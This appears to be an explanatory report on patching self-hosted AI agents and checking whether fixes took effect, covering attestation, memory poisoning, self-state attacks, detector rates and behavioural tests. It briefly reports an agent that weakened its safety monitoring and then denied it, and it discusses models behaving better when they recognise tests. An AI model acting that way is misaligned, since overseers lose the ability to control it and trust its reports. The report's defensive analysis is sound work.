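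Under a minimum-version rule, old versions stop working until their owners update them. Anthropic has forced updates to old versions of Claude Code this way. The maker of an open-source agent has less power to enforce this rule, because an owner can remove the check or report a false version number. The rule also works only if version numbers can be put in order. A copy with the newest version number would pass the check even if it still had an old edited skill.

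Revoking keys works even when the maker has no control over the software. If the owner of an abandoned copy cancels its access to email and cloud storage, the agent can no longer do much harm there. Services can sometimes revoke keys themselves. Anthropic, for example, deactivates its API keys when GitHub finds them in public code. But mail services and model providers usually can't tell that a key belongs to a vulnerable agent, so the owner often has to act first.

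### Blocking a harmful skill

A harmful skill may need to be removed before anyone can write a replacement. The Next Web reports that Koi Security audited 2,857 skills on ClawHub, OpenClaw's public collection, and found 341 malicious ones. Removing them from ClawHub prevents new downloads but doesn't delete the copies already on users' machines. ClawHub can't contact everyone affected because it records an installation only if the user is logged in and hasn't turned reporting off, according to OpenClaw's *Telemetry*.

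Browsers such as Firefox have a better method. Firefox regularly downloads a list of harmful extensions from Mozilla and disables any that the user has installed. An agent harness could check its skills against a similar list of hashes, but a single edit would change a skill's hash and could let it escape the block. Recording each skill's original source separately would make the block harder to evade, whether deliberately or by accident.

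Another option is to block a whole category and let owners approve exceptions. Anthropic (2026) changed a default in its settings for companies that manage Claude's desktop program, so desktop extensions no longer load unless someone explicitly enables them. Administrators can also now send each user a list of permitted plugin collections from a server. These controls work only on copies whose software enforces them. Before version 2026.3.31, OpenClaw could install a plugin after a failed security scan if the owner ignored the warning, according to GCVE's *CVE-2026-41377* (2026).

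### Owners who want control

Many people choose a self-hosted agent because they don't want a company to change or disable it remotely, and past incidents give them some reason for concern. CrowdStrike's customers could choose when to install new versions of Falcon, but not when to receive the file that crashed their machines. In May 2019, Firefox disabled almost everyone's extensions, including privacy tools that some people relied on for their safety, because Mozilla had let a certificate used to check extensions expire.

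Automatic updates also give power to whoever controls the source of the update. One skill on ClawHub, *OpenClaw Auto‑Updater (Safe + Scheduled + Summary)*, updates OpenClaw and every installed skill once a day. ClawHub's scanner flags the risk that this could install changes the owner has never reviewed. If an attacker took over a popular skill, agents that use both it and the updater would receive the malicious version within a day. The maker's own security fixes are better suited to automatic installation than skills from strangers.

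OpenClaw owners can turn off automatic installation, and a single setting also stops the daily check and its notices. An owner who uses that setting will need another way to hear about flaws, such as the project's advisories.

A maker can respect most of these objections by blocking as little as possible. If a skill makes reports public, the harness can disable its upload command while the agent continues to answer email. The harness should show the owner what it has blocked and why, and let them restore the command after reading the warning. The case for allowing an override is weaker when the flaw mainly endangers other people. An owner can reasonably accept a risk to their own files, but a compromised agent that sends fraudulent invoices harms people who never agreed to the risk. The mail service can suspend that agent's account even if the agent runs on downloaded weights and its owner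 refuses every update.

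## How can anyone check that a fix has taken effect?

After releasing a patch, a maker usually counts the copies that report the new version number. That number can be much higher than the number of safe copies, because the statement "the fix has taken effect" combines five separate claims:

1. The maker delivered the patch to the copy.
2. The updater installed it.
3. The copy is running the corrected code.
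4. The patch has removed the flaw in this particular copy, with its own edits and memory.
5. The flaw stays removed as the copy continues to learn.

Suppose a flaw let outsiders write to an agent's memory, and the maker sends a patch to 1,000 copies of the agent. Each row of the table counts only the copies that also passed the checks in the rows above it.

| Claim | Copies | Why the others drop out |
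|---|---|---|
| Delivered | 1,000 | – |
| Installed | 940 | The updater stopped or skipped the code |
| Running | 900 | Nobody has restarted the agent |
| Flaw removed, with no local edit that cancels the fix | 855 | An old edit bypasses the new check |
| Flaw removed, and memory also clean | 830 | An instruction planted before the patch is still there |

A version count suggests that 94 per cent of copies are fixed, but the true figure is 83 per cent. The difference is 110 unfixed copies whose owners have good reason to think those copies are safe. Tesla's Autopilot remedy raised a similar problem, since nearly every recalled car had received it but whether it worked was disputed.

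The fifth claim has no row because its count changes over time. If 2 per cent of the remaining safe copies lost the fix each month, through new edits or restored backups, about 735 of the original 830 would still have it after six months (830 × 0.98^6).

### Update receipts

Hermes Agent keeps fairly good evidence for the first three claims. According to Nous Research's *Updating & Uninstalling*, every update writes a receipt file that other programs can read, and Hermes keeps the last 20. Each receipt lists the Hermes processes running before the update, each step of the update, anything the updater skipped and why, and how the restarts went.

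The restarts matter because a running program normally keeps using the code it loaded when it started, even after an updater replaces the files on disk. After the restarts, the Hermes updater has each gateway (the process that connects the agent to chat services) report which code it is running, and compares that with the newly installed code. If a gateway is still running the old code, the updater prints a warning with the command for restarting it, and later Hermes commands repeat the warning until someone restarts the gateway.

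The update still ends with the code for success because the new files are in place, so an administrator's script that checks only this code would count the copy as fixed. Some delays are deliberate. A gateway finishes its current work before restarting, which can take up to 30 minutes by default, and a scheduled update that runs inside the gateway can leave the restart for later. The updater never restarts certain background processes that the owner started by hand. It saves a reminder for each one and removes the reminder only when that exact process has ended.

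These receipts support claims one to three on a single machine. They can't support the fourth, because the updater compares the running process with whatever code is on disk. If the update restored an old local edit that cancels the fix, both will contain the edit, so the comparison will succeed. Nous Research recommends checking the source folder for unexpected changes after each update. This would reveal the edit, but the owner would still have to work out what it does.

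In OpenClaw's new system of sealed releases, the check of the running process also covers the build, the plugins and the chat connections. The updater then repeats its trial start on a fresh private copy of the agent's data and confirms that the live process hasn't changed in the meantime. It doesn't give the model a test task, so these checks can't establish the fourth claim either. The saved record of the checks shows only what they found when they ran, so reading it later doesn't test the process running at that point.

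### Why a copy's own report is weak evidence

Hermes records the version that the gateway itself reports. This is good enough for finding a forgotten restart, because an outdated gateway that nobody has tampered with will report its version correctly. But if an intruder or the agent has altered the gateway's code, the reported version may be wrong.

Signing the report doesn't solve this. Sokolov (2026), in *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence*, points out that everything in an agent's signed activity log comes from the software whose integrity is in question. The signature shows which key signed the log, but not what software used the key. Uptane's signed reports from cars have the same weakness.

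Asking the model is worse, because it can't see its own harness except through its tools and notes, so it may repeat a version number it stored months ago. A planted instruction could also specify what the model should answer when someone asks about it. In October 2026, OpenAI described an agent that had weakened its safety monitoring and then falsely denied doing so. Problems that an agent reports are still worth following up, but its assurance that nothing is wrong should count for very little.

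### Who measures, who signs and who judges

Attestation gets the report from a part of the machine that the agent can't alter. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, describes the IETF's general design, which separates jobs that a self-report combines. The machine being checked, called the attester, has a protected component that measures the other software and signs the measurements, which RATS calls evidence. A verifier evaluates the evidence, and a relying party, such as a bank's server, uses the result to decide whether to deal with the machine.

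The verifier needs information from two other parties. The hardware maker usually vouches for the component that signs, and the software maker usually supplies the reference values, which are the measurements to expect from approved software.

Suppose an online accounting service wants to accept only agents that run a corrected harness:

1. The service sends the owner's machine a nonce, a random number that it will use only once.
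2. The machine's protected component has already computed the harness's hash before starting it. A security chip now signs this hash together with the nonce.
3. The verifier checks the signature and the nonce, then looks for the hash in the maker's list of corrected releases.
4. The verifier signs its result, and the service allows or refuses access.

Each software layer normally measures the next one before starting it, much as in a phone's verified start-up, rather than measuring itself, as Birkholz and colleagues explain. The operating system could therefore measure the agent's harness.

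The nonce stops the machine from replaying an old signature, but the chip can still put a new signature on an old measurement. If the agent started three weeks ago, the chip may be signing a hash taken then. Even a measurement taken a moment ago can be out of date, because the software may have changed since.

### No expected value for memory

Let h be the hash that the machine reports and G the set of hashes that the verifier accepts. The test is

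h ∈ G

For a harness with three corrected releases, G contains three hashes, and the same method works for downloaded weights. But an agent's memory has no known good version, so nobody can write down G for it. Even if there were only 40 possible notes, each either present or absent, an agent could have about 1.1 trillion (2^40) different memories.

RATS lets a verifier accept a range of values, or check that every item belongs to an approved set, instead of requiring an exact match. The verifier could confirm that all of an agent's skills are on a company's list, or that its memory hasn't suddenly doubled in size. These limits are useful, but a false sentence of ordinary length in the agent's memory would pass. A hash can also confirm that memory hasn't changed since the owner last reviewed it, but this check will fail daily if the agent is always learning.

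Another approach is to attest each change to an agent's memory instead of the memory's contents. *MutMem* (Saidi, 2026) describes a memory system that signs every change to an entry's weight, which controls how readily the agent retrieves that entry. Anyone with the right public keys can tell an authorised change from an edit made directly in the database. The system also keeps suspicious entries but attaches signed labels to them, such as "poison likely". In a test with 100 questions, planted text appeared among the agent's five retrieved entries 94 times without the labels and never with them.

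The detector used for those labels looked for groups of passages from one session that began with the same unusual wording, as the planted passages did. It might well miss a single sentence written to look like company policy, such as the one in Ruflo's store. A correctly signed memory can still be false, as with MemLineage's signed entries, and both Saidi and *The Cognitive Continuity Test* (2026) acknowledge this.

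### Current work on attesting agents

Recent proposals mostly measure the parts of an agent whose correct values are known in advance. *Entity Attestation Token (EAT) Profile for Autonomous AI Agents* (Messous, Morand and Liu, 2026) proposes a standard set of claims for an agent to present, including hashes of its model and its input policy, a list of the services it may call, and a reference to its software components. The proposal has no claim for learned memory, and it mentions prompts and tools only as possible later additions. For a model that runs on a provider's servers, it relies on the model's name and the provider's assurance. It was an individual draft, valid until August 2026.

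*Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (2025) measures the agent's code, models and adapters, as well as the user's inputs. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) compares an agent's model, tools and system prompt with approved versions, but only in a simulation. It runs this check when a request first enters a network of cooperating organisations and doesn't repeat it for agents that handle the request later.

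Sokolov used a software imitation of a security chip to test whether evidence from such a chip could verify an agent's activity log. The verifier accepted fresh evidence from the approved set-up, flagged a changed model measurement, detected replayed evidence, and rejected a forged log entry. The model measurement was a stand-in value, so the experiment shows that the steps work together but not that anyone has secured a real agent this way.

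Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026) reported the most practical test in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*. They ran an OpenClaw agent in a protected environment on Amazon's cloud, with a guardrail, a program that checks the agent's requests and answers. The hardware signed proof that a particular version of the guardrail had checked each answer. Verification caught all 210 simulated attempts to alter the guardrail, the proof or the answer. Guardrail checks and answers took 25 to 38 per cent longer than in an ordinary set-up, and the server cost about 18 times as much per hour as a small one that could run OpenClaw.

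This proof covers only the guardrail. The researchers deliberately left the agent unmeasured so that its developer could keep it private. One of the guardrails caught only 54 per cent of unsafe examples. A developer that added such a guardrail to fix a flaw could prove it was running on every copy of the agent, but the guardrail would still often fail to catch the flaw.

Protected hardware will also run whatever code it receives, as *AI Identity* (2026) notes, and *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (2026) warns that an agent running on it can still silently acquire new tools. *Attestation is All You Need* (2026) therefore describes a system for supercomputers that attests an agent's behaviour, checking whether its observed actions fit limits derived from its authorised job. This is closer to the fourth claim, but a harmful action can still fall within the job, such as when an agent that is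 supposed to upload reports sends one to the wrong place.

Attestation can also let a provider enforce patches. The Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure* (2026) describes releasing confidential weights only to an approved serving program on the customer's machine. A provider could remove a flawed program from the approved list, and copies that needed the weights would have to update. This doesn't work for weights that anyone can download.

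### Changes that look like normal use

Attestation mostly describes a copy at one moment, so checking the fifth claim also requires watching for later changes. *Self-State Attacks on Self-Hosted AI Agents* (Chen, Denis and colleagues, 2026) tests how well an operating system can do this. The paper uses "self-state" to mean the files containing the memory, instructions and settings that shape an agent's later behaviour. It assumes that an outsider has already misled the agent, which then damages these files using its normal permissions.

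The researchers classified attacks by target, method, size and timing. The target could be memory, instructions or settings. The method could be modifying content, adding to it, deleting it or making it unreadable. The size of the change ranged from a whole file down to four bytes or fewer. Timing covered patterns such as a single change or many small ones spread over a long period. For single changes, target, method and size gave 23 valid combinations, which the researchers expanded into 43 operations on particular files.

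The experiments used a simplified version of OpenClaw on Linux, with tasks in coding, research, system administration and general assistance. The researchers recorded 55 attack runs. In 35, hostile text led the model to make a lasting change. In the other 20, the researchers carried out the damaging operation directly under the agent's account. For comparison, they recorded 236 normal runs and set aside 60 of them to measure false alarms.

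They first tried to protect the main memory file against six ways of changing or removing it. Making the file read-only stopped three, and making it both read-only and owned by the administrator's account stopped four. A setting that makes the file unchangeable stopped all six, as did the Linux security tools AppArmor and Landlock, but these three controls also blocked an update that the operator had approved. None of the five controls could stop every attack and still let the agent learn.

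Detection involved a similar trade-off. The table shows six of the nine detectors they tested.

| Detector | What it looks for | Attacks it could assess | Attacks flagged | Normal runs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIDE | Any changed file | 55 of 55 | 52 | 32 of 60 |
| Falco | Actions that match set rules | 55 of 55 | 43 | 21 of 60 |
| STIDE | Unfamiliar sequences of system calls | 55 of 55 | 55 | 58 of 60 |
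| UNICORN | Unusual links between programs and files | 41 of 55 | 35 | 35 of 47 |
| Statistical model for each kind of work | Unusual size or timing of changes | 23 of 55 | 20 | 7 of 60 |
| Decision tree (CART) | Learned patterns in size and timing | 23 of 55 | 15 | 3 of 60 |

AIDE flagged all 32 normal runs in which the agent changed its own files, and none of the 28 in which it didn't. It detects learning as reliably as it detects attacks. The decision tree raised far fewer false alarms but could assess fewer than half of the attacks. If ten of a fleet's 1,000 runs were attacks, the tree would, at these rates, flag about 50 normal runs and six or seven attacks, even if it could assess all ten. An owner who kept getting mostly false alarms would probably soon ignore them.

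The system was much better at identifying who had changed a file. In 21 pairs of attack and normal runs, it named the changed file and traced the change to the agent every time. This doesn't distinguish attacks from normal runs, because the agent made the change in both. When another account held the backups, Chen and colleagues restored the files after all eight attacks they tested. Backups under the agent's own account didn't survive an attack that also targeted them.

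Some attacks look exactly like normal operation. Let a be a harmful change, ℓ a legitimate one, and π(x) everything a detector sees about a change x, such as the account, file, type of operation and size. If

π(a) = π(ℓ)

then the detector must give both the same verdict. For example, an agent might add a 60-byte line to its memory because its owner prefers short emails, or because a hostile email told it to. A detector that sees only the account, file and size can't tell these apart. One that reads the text might, though memory scanners make many mistakes too.

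It is unclear how many attacks the operating system cannot distinguish from normal use. In its July 2026 abstract, *Self-State Attacks on Self-Hosted AI Agents* concluded that a combination of defences worked against most kinds of attack and left a small number in this group. The revised paper drops that conclusion and doesn't give an estimate. Its results suggest that the practical problem is larger than the July version implied, because detectors also performed poorly on attacks that differ from normal changes. But these results come from one simplified agent and 20 test scenarios, so the exact rates may not apply to other products.

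The researchers recommend making each update to the agent's own files a separate step, for example by having a trusted program decide whether to allow it. An owner could then also see what had changed since the fix was last checked, and check it again if any of the changes mattered.

### Behavioural tests

The most direct way to test the fourth claim is to run the copy on tasks that used to trigger the flaw and see what it does. The number of trials matters, as it does when a maker tries to reproduce a reported flaw. If a planted instruction shows up in a fraction p of trials, the chance that n trials all look clean is (1 − p)^n.

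| Trials in which the instruction shows | Chance that 100 trials miss it | Clean trials needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | Less than 0.01% | 29 |
| 1% | 37% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 90% | 2,995 |

If an instruction affects the agent's behaviour in 1 per cent of trials, a hundred trials will miss it more than a third of the time. That figure holds only if the trials are independent. Each trial should start from the same saved state, because an agent that remembers earlier trials may behave differently in later ones. The trials should run on a duplicate of the copy being checked, and the duplicate should be unable to send real emails or payments.

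Testing many copies once each can miss a fault that repeated tests of one copy would probably find. In the fleet of 1,000, 25 copies had the fix but still held a planted instruction. If each instruction shows in 1 per cent of trials, one trial on every copy has a 22 per cent chance of revealing at least one of them (1 − 0.99^25). Running 299 trials on every copy would take 299,000 trials in total.

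The value of p depends partly on which tasks the tester chooses. The instruction planted in Ruflo's store mattered only when an agent wrote a deployment script. If one trial in 50 includes a request for such a script and the agent obeys the instruction half the time, p is 1 per cent. If every trial includes that request, p is 50 per cent and five clean trials are enough for 95 per cent confidence. A tester who knows what the attacker wanted can therefore run far fewer trials. Otherwise the tests may never include the trigger, especially if it is a particular date, supplier or phrase.

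Testers should also run the same trials on an unpatched copy. If the flaw doesn't appear there either, the trials probably don't trigger it, and a clean result on the patched copy is weak evidence that the fix worked.

A model may also recognise a test from signs such as an empty inbox, invented company names or a missing payment service, and might then behave more carefully than usual. Suppose it would follow a planted instruction in 1 per cent of ordinary tasks but recognises 80 per cent of trials as tests and behaves well in those. It would then follow the instruction in only 0.2 per cent of trials, and the tester would need 1,497 clean trials instead of 299. If the model recognises every trial, no number of trials is enough. Replaying the owner's real tasks makes tests harder to recognise, but the owner has to agree because those tasks may contain private information.

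### Detecting a changed hosted model

Some fixes are changes to a hosted model, whose weights the owner can't inspect. Researchers have developed statistical tests for noticing when such a model has changed. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) compares the weights at the first check, θ₀, with those at a later one, θ₁. The test has to choose between

H₀: θ₀ = θ₁ and H₁: θ₀ ≠ θ₁

using only the model's answers. A false positive reports a change that didn't happen, and a false negative misses a real one. The aim is to keep the sum of the two error rates low without sending many requests.

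*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) studies an especially cheap test, which sends the same short prompt each time and records the probabilities the model gives to the most likely choices for a single token (a word or part of a word). Because most modifications affect nearly all of a model's weights, even a change made for another purpose may shift these probabilities slightly. The test works only if the provider reveals the probabilities.

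If the model's weights are public, an owner can compare the service with a trusted copy. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) takes one answer from the service and several from the trusted copy for each prompt, then ranks the service's answer among the others by a score. If both run the same model, the service's answers should be spread evenly across the ranks over many prompts. If they cluster at one end, the models probably differ. *API-TAIL* (2026) calculates how likely the service's answers are under the claimed model, without needing comparison answers for each prompt.

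When a test detects a change in a model, the result is hard to interpret. *API-TAIL* notes that the software and hardware that run a model can alter its answers even when the weights stay the same. A dishonest provider may also be able to imitate the features that some tests use to identify a model. A daily test with a 1 per cent false-positive rate would raise three or four false alarms a year. Even a real change may have nothing to do with the fix.

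These tests are therefore most useful for deciding when to repeat a behavioural test. If a provider announces a safety fix and a sensitive test detects no change, the new model may not have reached the owner yet. If the test detects an unannounced change months later, the owner has good reason to check whether the fix still works with the agent's notes.

### What Rice's theorem rules out

A maker can't replace all this testing with a program that examines any agent, including one that has rewritten itself, and always correctly determines whether the flaw is gone. Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, rules out such a program. By this theorem, if some programs have a certain property of what programs do and others lack it, no procedure can correctly decide for every possible program whether it has that property.

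The argument is short. Suppose a perfect checker could tell whether a program ever makes a file public. Take any program P and any input x, and build a new program Q that does two things:

1. Q runs P on x inside a simulation that can't publish anything.
2. If P finishes, Q makes a file public.

Q makes a file public only if P finishes on x, so the checker's answer about Q would also reveal whether P finishes. But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can answer that question for every program and input, so the perfect checker can't exist.

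The theorem still allows a proof that one particular program is safe. It also allows a checker that sometimes returns "unknown" but is right whenever it gives a definite answer. Strictly, the theorem applies to machines with unlimited memory. A real computer has a finite number of possible states, but far too many to check one by one.

Designers can also make the part that needs checking much smaller. Suppose every upload passes through a gate in the harness, which allows or blocks it based on ten yes-or-no facts, such as whether the destination is public and whether the owner has confirmed the upload. The gate has 1,024 possible inputs (2^10), and a computer can test all of them almost instantly. The gate blocks forbidden uploads whatever the agent's memory contains, so nobody has to predict what the agent will learn.

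This works only if the agent can't alter the gate, send files by another route or give false answers to the ten questions. Jin and colleagues similarly suggest limiting the unmeasured part of an agent to text that can't run as a program, so that this part can't bypass the guardrail. Such limits make an agent less flexible, and they work only for rules that can be written exactly in code. For example, a gate can block public uploads but can't reliably block bad security advice like the advice Cisco got from Claude Code.

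Suppose the 25 planted instructions in the fleet of 1,000 tell agents to make reports public. If the patch included an upload gate, it would stop those uploads even before anyone found the instructions. If the harness also ran from files the agents couldn't change, they could not have made the edits that cancelled the fix on another 45 copies. The maker could then concentrate on the 100 copies that haven't installed the patch or restarted, which are much easier to find.
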